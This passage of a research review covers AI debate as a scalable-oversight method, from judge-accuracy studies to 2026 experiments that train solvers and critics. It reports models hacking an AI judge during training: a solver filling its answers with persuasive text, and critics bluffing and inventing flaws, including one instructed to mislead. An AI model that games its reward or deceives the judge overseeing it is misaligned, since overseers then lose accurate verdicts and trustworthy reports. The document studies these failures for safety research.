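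It may not be typical of the failures, however. The researchers examined correct verdicts to see how often the judge had done its own checking. In the three successful pairings, it had done so in at least 91% of correct debate verdicts. For gpt-oss the share fell from 82% in consultancy to 31% in debate, and for the smaller Qwen pair from 67% to 53%. But in both of these pairings the critic was also no better than the judge at classifying solutions, so even a judge that copied the critic every time would have gained nothing. The weak critic may therefore explain the failure just as well as the careless judge does. The five pairings cannot separate the two explanations, because the judge was careless in exactly the pairings where the critic was weak.

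The June update also casts doubt on how much the successful judges were checking. The larger Qwen critic's judge had a recall of 0.875 when the critic was right and 0.466 when it was wrong. Some of the drop probably came from harder questions. Elasky and colleagues nevertheless concluded that much of debate's benefit probably came from a better critic whose opinion the judge was "likely just rubber stamping". Their earlier figures on checking covered only correct verdicts, so a judge could appear careful in them and still accept the critic's mistakes.

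In the successful pairings, rebuttals rarely changed the verdict. Judges who saw only the critic's opening statement reached the same verdict as in the full debate 94% to 99% of the time. Kenton and colleagues had also found no benefit from extra rounds. Both results suggest that judges used debates mainly for a second opinion.

A researcher who had worked on earlier debate experiments questioned whether this was debate, since a critic that is free to agree doesn't have to attack. The researcher said the setup sounded more like "a scaffolded grader", meaning a judge with an assistant, and argued that the adversarial case is the one that matters for scalable oversight. Elasky and colleagues accepted that their protocol was not adversarial. Kenton had suggested letting the critic choose its side to make the comparison with open consultancy fair, and they hoped to train models on both this version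 and the zero-sum one.

The objection seems right about what the results can support. Debaters in the 2018 proposal could also agree on an answer, but each was rewarded only for winning. In this experiment the critic had no incentive to mislead the judge, so the results show that weak judges can benefit from a stronger model's honest second opinion. If the judges were largely copying that opinion, they would be poorly protected against a critic that lied.

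The same researcher worried that macro-F1 gives a higher score to a judge whose verdicts are more evenly split, even if it is guessing. Elasky and colleagues recalculated their results using balanced accuracy, the average of the judge's accuracy on correct and on incorrect solutions, which doesn't. The three original successes still showed gains of 13 to 14 points.

### Human judges and model judges

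People might do better than models as judges of the same kind of debate. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) tested both kinds of judge in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*. Claude Opus 4.5 debated itself over 100 pairs of statements about ten scientific and technological developments, with no hidden text. One pair was about whether the United States banned supersonic passenger flights in the 1970s or only funded research into them. Judges chose a statement before the debate and again after it, so their first choice serves as a direct QA baseline.

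Carro and colleagues balanced the judges' starting beliefs. About half in each condition began with the right general belief about the topic, such as that supersonic aircraft exist, and about half with the wrong one. The experiment could therefore detect whether debate corrected judges or misled them. Because of this balancing, the judges' initial accuracy is a poor measure of what the public knows.

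The human experiments had 507 participants across five conditions. In the main debate condition, accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6% (*p* = 0.028). Those percentages imply 92 people, 38 of whom were right before the debate and 53 after it. In consultancy, accuracy fell from 51.3% to 48.8%, which is not a significant change.

The debate group's improvement is reasonable evidence that people learned something from the debates. The comparison with consultancy is weaker evidence. The debate group started ten points behind the consultancy group and finished nine ahead, but with groups of 80 to 90 people, a nine-point gap in final accuracy could easily arise by chance.

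Another group read a debate and then answered a different question on the same topic. For instance, after the debate about supersonic flight policy, the question might be whether a crash in 2000 involved a commercial or a test flight. Accuracy rose from 50.6% before the debate to 58.4% after it. Carro and colleagues take this as a sign that the benefit carries over to related questions, but the gain was not statistically significant, and the 95% confidence interval for final accuracy ran from 49% to 67%.

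Results for model judges, with no beliefs assigned to them, were mixed:

| Judge | Before debate | After debate | Significant? |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 85% | 90% | Yes (*p* = 0.044) |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 93% | 96% | No |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 92% | 91% | No |
| GPT-4o | 86% | 85% | No |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 85% | 79% | No (*p* = 0.068) |
| Gemma-3-4B | 72% | 48% | Yes (*p* < 0.01) |

The paper's title is too sweeping, since GPT-5.2 did improve. Carro and colleagues also offer a mundane explanation for the difference between people and models. The larger models already knew most of the facts and had little room to improve, whereas the human judges started out less accurate than a coin toss.

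The study was about whether debate can change existing beliefs, so the researchers also ran the debates with judges instructed to hold either a true or a false general belief about the topic. With a false belief, Gemini 2.5 Pro was right 4% of the time before the debates and 20% after them, while Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 13% to 8%. These figures are hard to interpret because the prompt told the judge both to answer from the assigned point of view and to revise it if the debate gave strong enough reasons. A judge that kept its false belief may have been following the first instruction.

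The results without assigned beliefs are better evidence about judging. Gemma-3-4B was right 72% of the time on its own, but did no better than chance after reading debates by the model that had helped the human judges. Lack of room to improve cannot explain that drop. GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4 started at almost the same accuracy, but GPT-5.2 improved with debate while Claude Sonnet 4 got worse, although its decline could be chance. Carro and colleagues tentatively suggest that debate works best when the judge is neither too close to the debaters in ability nor too far behind. The July 2024 results were weak evidence for the same idea. However, the human judges in Carro and colleagues' study benefited from debate despite presumably being the furthest behind.

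## September 2024 to August 2026: training models by debate

The debaters in the July 2024 study had not been trained on judges' verdicts. The argument in the 2018 proposal applies to debaters trained to equilibrium, and a model that has only been prompted to debate may be far from that point. Training could make debate much more useful by making debaters better at finding and explaining flaws, but it could also ruin debate, because they might learn to exploit the judge's mistakes.

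*Judge hacking* is learning to win a judge's approval by exploiting its errors instead of by being right. It is a form of reward hacking, and it threatens any use of *reinforcement learning from AI feedback* (RLAIF), where an AI judge's verdict is the reward. Training reinforces every wrong answer that the judge approves, so a tactic that occasionally fools the judge can become common.

Training also changes the measure of success. Earlier researchers mostly measured how often the judge reached the right verdict, but a developer who trains a model by debate wants the model itself to answer correctly. Google DeepMind's oversight team says in its blog post on *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* that it keeps only the model's first answer after training. The critiques are meant to make the reward more accurate.

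### Early attempts

Arnesen, Rein and Michael (2024), in *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy*, trained Llama 3 8B, a small open model, to debate hard QuALITY questions with the story hidden from the judge, GPT-4-Turbo. Before fine-tuning, the judge agreed with the consultant 72% of the time, so they first fine-tuned it on human verdicts to make its confidence better match how often it was right. The debater then trained by arguing against copies of itself, without using correct answers. At each turn it wrote two alternative speeches, the debate continued from both, and training made the debater more likely to produce the speech that left the judge more confident in the debater's side.

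The trained debater won 67% of its debates against other versions of itself, up from 31%, and the judge's accuracy rose by four percentage points (*p* < 10⁻⁶). Consultants also became more convincing with training, but training them did not make the judge more accurate. Unlike the judge in Radhakrishnan's 2023 experiment, this one never trained on the new debaters' transcripts, so the gain is more clearly due to the debaters.

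Rebuttal contributed little to debate's advantage over a single consultant. Averaged over the stages of training, the judge was right 68% of the time with one consultant, 75% with two consultants who argued for opposite answers without seeing each other's speeches, and 77% with a debate. Reading both sides therefore accounted for seven of the nine percentage points that debate gained.

However, training against an opponent did seem to teach better habits. After training, the debater quoted almost twice as many words from the story as before. Its tactics also worked on a different judge, an untrained GPT-4o. The correlation between win rates with the two judges was 0.98 for debaters but only 0.51 for consultants, which suggests that the consultants had partly learned the quirks of one judge.

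Because training is expensive, Gould and colleagues (2026), at the research group Arcadia Alignment, used best-of-N selection as a stand-in for training. For each of 28 questions, Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote 50 solutions and 50 critiques of each solution, and a weaker model judged the results. They then calculated each solution's chance of being selected if the solver drew *n* solutions at random, with replacement, and kept the one that scored best against the critic. If *N* solutions are ranked from 1 (worst) to *N* (best), the chance for the one ranked *k* is (*k*/*N*)ⁿ − ((*k* − 1)/*N*)ⁿ. With 50 solutions and ten draws, the solver keeps the top-ranked solution 18% of the time, up from 2% with one draw.

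On programming problems with no critic, stronger selection made the solver win more often but answer correctly less often. Adding a critic reversed this. A rebuttal round helped further on programming and visual puzzles but reduced accuracy on formal proofs. Selecting the critic's most damaging critiques made no measurable difference compared with using its ordinary ones. If this also holds in real training, a developer could use a fixed critic instead of training two models against each other. But best-of-N only chooses among outputs the model already produces, so it cannot reveal tactics that would emerge after many training updates.

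Such tactics did emerge when Wells and colleagues (2026) trained debaters by reinforcement learning on mathematics problems. According to *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, the solver became more accurate, but the critic learned to exploit the judge with spurious critiques. A solver can improve even if the judge rejects most correct solutions, as long as it rejects wrong ones more often. The starting model could already solve most of the problems, and the researchers limited its reasoning to 768 tokens, so some of the improvement may have come from recovering ability that this limit had suppressed.

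Guan and Hou (2026), in *When Debate Fails*, had less success with a protocol in which one model breaks a claim into parts and another estimates the probability that each part is true. They trained models of one billion parameters on QuALITY, and the models settled into strategies that exploited the estimator's weaknesses or conveyed no information. Guan and Hou attribute this to a mismatch between the equilibrium in the theory and what training can reach, but it is hard to rule out that models this small failed because they lacked ability.

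### The August 2026 experiment

In *A Summary of Recent Work (July 2026)*, Shah and Farquhar (2026) wrote that Google DeepMind's amplified oversight team was spending most of its effort on empirical work on debate, which it had not yet published. A month later, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues released *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*.

They trained a model of the Gemini 2.5 Flash class on problems similar to those in the American Invitational Mathematics Examination, a high-school competition. As *solver*, the model writes a solution that ends in a final answer. As *critic*, the same model writes a short critique of the solution. The judge, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, reads both and decides whether the final answer is correct. The judge is frozen, meaning training never changes it.

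The judge votes eight times on each exchange. If six votes go to the solver, the solver receives a reward of 0.75 and the critic 0.25. The two rewards add up to one before any penalties for length or format. The solver and critic can both reason privately at any length, but the critique is limited to 50, 100 or 150 words, depending on the run.

The team compared debate with two alternatives. One was RLAIF without a critic, in which the judge sees only the solution. The other rewarded the solver for matching the true answer, which gives an approximate upper limit on what a judge could achieve. In the debate and RLAIF runs, the team used the true answers only to measure the results.

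The judge was not much weaker than the solver. It solved 66.7% of the held-out problems on its own. The solver started slightly below that accuracy and passed it early in training.

To track judge hacking, the team used the *Matthews correlation coefficient*, which measures how well the judge's verdicts match the truth. A score of 1 means perfect agreement, 0 means no better than chance, and −1 means that every verdict is wrong. True positives (TP) are correct solutions that the judge approves, and false negatives (FN) are correct solutions that it rejects. True negatives (TN) are wrong solutions that it rejects, and false positives (FP) are wrong solutions that it approves. The coefficient is

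(TP × TN − FP × FN) / √((TP + FP)(TP + FN)(TN + FP)(TN + FN))

Here is an invented example with 100 solutions, 70 of them correct:

| | Before hacking | After hacking |
|---|---|---|
| Correct and approved (TP) | 60 | 68 |
| Correct but rejected (FN) | 10 | 2 |
| Wrong and rejected (TN) | 20 | 6 |
| Wrong but approved (FP) | 10 | 24 |
| Matthews correlation | 0.52 | 0.29 |

Before hacking, the coefficient is (60 × 20 − 10 × 10)/√(70 × 70 × 30 × 30), or 1,100/2,100. After hacking, the judge approves 92 solutions instead of 70, so the solver's reward rises even though its answers are no better. The fall in the judge's accuracy, from 80% to 74%, understates the damage, because the gap between its approval rates for correct and wrong solutions shrinks from 52 percentage points to 17.

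In the real experiment, the solver quickly learned to hack the judge when there was no critic. Its reward kept rising while its accuracy peaked and then declined. It filled its solutions with text designed to sway the judge, and by 30% of the way through training, one such tactic appeared in about 90% of them. The judge's written evaluations shrank from about 3,000 words to 500 and became more superficial, although the judge had not changed.

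With a critic, the judge's Matthews correlation stayed stable for much longer, and the solver did not develop the same manipulative tactics. In one debate, the solver had to find the minimum value of an expression in three positive numbers. The critic pointed out that no three positive numbers could produce the solver's answer, and the judge checked this and rejected the solution. In another, the critic invented a flaw in a correct solution, and the judge worked through the algebra and dismissed the objection.

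Peak accuracy on held-out problems was 72.6% without a critic, 74.7% with debate and 77.3% with true answers. Debate recovered 2.1 points of the 4.7-point gap between no critic and true answers, which is the 45% the team reports.

Two points is a small gain, and the team considers it more important that accuracy stayed near its peak with debate. In practice, a developer would use an AI judge where there is no answer key, and would have no direct way to tell when accuracy had started to fall. Such a developer could reach the baseline's 72.6% only by happening to stop training at the right time, whereas stopping late did little harm with debate.

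The team also trained on a random fifth of the problems. Learning to convince the judge carried over fairly well to new problems, while learning from true answers carried over poorly. The researchers suggest that a judge's weaknesses are similar across problems, while mathematical skills are more specific. If so, training on even a few problems where the judge is easy to fool could teach a model to fool it on others too.

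### A weaker judge and deceptive players

The team next weakened the judge by turning off its private reasoning and limiting its reply to fewer than fifty words, so that it was unlikely to solve the problems itself. The solver hacked this judge faster. Adding a critique slowed the deterioration, and letting the solver write a rebuttal slowed it further. With the rebuttal, training under the weakened judge reached nearly the same accuracy as training under the standard judge with only a critique.

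This result is more hopeful for longer debates than that of Kenton and colleagues, who found in 2024 that extra rounds made no significant difference. It seems to depend on the judge being weak, since rebuttals brought no advantage under the standard judge in preliminary runs. The debates were poor. The critic often bluffed, and the solver responded with accusations and emphatic formatting, although the judge focused more on the mathematics when it saw a rebuttal.

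In another test, the researchers instructed the solver to deceive the judge with a convincing solution whose final answer was wrong. At first it followed the instruction, sometimes clumsily. As training continued, it ignored the instruction and solved the problems properly, presumably because a correct solution was the easier way to win. It eventually reached about the same peak accuracy as it did with ordinary instructions.

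The solver also recovered without a critic, so the reward probably matters more here than debate does. The test is also mild, as the team acknowledges. A model that follows an instruction to give wrong answers differs from one that has acquired a lasting aim of its own. In the experiment with the weakened judge, the researchers also told the critic to mislead. The critic still invented errors after training, and the judge did worse, but the solver became about as accurate as in ordinary debate.

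A further experiment froze the solver and used the true answers to reward the critic. The critic learned to classify solutions as right or wrong reasonably well when rewarded for doing so, but it progressed slowly when rewarded for bringing the judge to the right verdict. The team suspects that the judge's verdicts were too noisy to learn from, or that the judge changed them too rarely. This fits the evidence from inference-only debates that a poor judge can reach the wrong verdict even when given a good argument.

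### Keeping the critic in check

Debate worked in this experiment only because the researchers restricted the critic. In preliminary runs with no word limit, critiques grew much longer and the critic won on almost all problems, because the judge favoured verbose arguments. The solver's accuracy then collapsed. Limits of 150 words or fewer prevented this, but they also leave less room to explain a subtle error. The researchers think debate training without some such restriction probably leads to judge hacking by default, and Carro and colleagues also describe preventing judge exploitation as an open challenge.

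The critic has an advantage because it can tailor its attack to a solution that is already fixed. The team instructed it in most runs to confirm correct solutions, but rewarded it for defeating them, and by late in training it rarely conceded. The team considers some of this acceptable. In its post on *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, it compares the ideal critic to a defence attorney who argues as strongly as possible whatever the truth. In the transcripts, however, it found a mixture of real objections and "silly, surface level attempts to convince the judge".

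### How strong is the evidence?

The team estimates a 99.87% probability that debate's peak accuracy is higher than the baseline's, but concedes that this is overconfident. The calculation treats every attempt at a problem as independent, but attempts at the same hard problem tend to fail together. It also pools three baseline runs and four debate runs, even though the debate runs differed in word limit or prompt.

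The 45% figure is even less certain, because only one run used true answers. Debate would have recovered 37% of the gap if that run had peaked one point higher, and 57% if it had peaked one point lower.

A bigger problem is that debate and the baseline did not train at the same speed. To keep two-player training stable, the team cut debate's learning rate, which controls how much each step changes the model, to a quarter of the baseline's. Only about half of each debate batch trained the solver's answers, and the rest trained the critic. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* does not report a critic-free baseline with matching settings in its main text or appendices.

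Slower learning could by itself delay judge hacking. The baseline solver's most common tactic reached 90% of solutions after 30% of training. At a quarter of the speed, reaching 90% would take 1.2 times the length of the whole run. The rebuttal experiment has a milder version of this problem. Each update trains one randomly chosen turn, so adding a third turn reduces the first answer's share of training from a half to a third.

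Slower learning is a less natural explanation for debate's higher peak. Debate's accuracy also levelled off about 40% of the way through training, when a solver that was only learning slowly should still have been improving. But a gentler training method can also raise the peak. *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) describes training on grade-school maths with a small AI judge and no critic. With no restraint on training, the model quickly hacked the judge. Either a penalty for drifting from the original model or a method that favours flatter regions of the reward landscape prevented excessive hacking, and the second gave better final performance. Neither is the same as a lower learning rate, and that judge could see the true answer, but the result shows that a critic is not always needed to prevent excessive hacking. A baseline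 with debate's learning rate and the same amount of solver training would show how much the critic contributes.

The evidence is also mixed on whether the critic must be trained. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues report that preliminary runs with a frozen critic did no better than the baseline, and conclude that solver and critic must train together. Gould and colleagues had found that a fixed critic was enough, but their selection method may have been too weak to show the benefit of a trained one. The August paper gives too little detail about its frozen-critic runs to settle the question.

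All of the August results come from mathematics, where a final answer is either right or wrong, and the judge could solve about two-thirds of the problems unaided. The team eventually wants to apply debate to "fuzzy" tasks, such as open-ended research and judging writing quality, where a judge may find it much harder to tell a sound argument from a merely plausible one. Those tasks have no answer key, so the team suggests training small models with a small judge and checking the results with a more powerful judge that is kept out of training.
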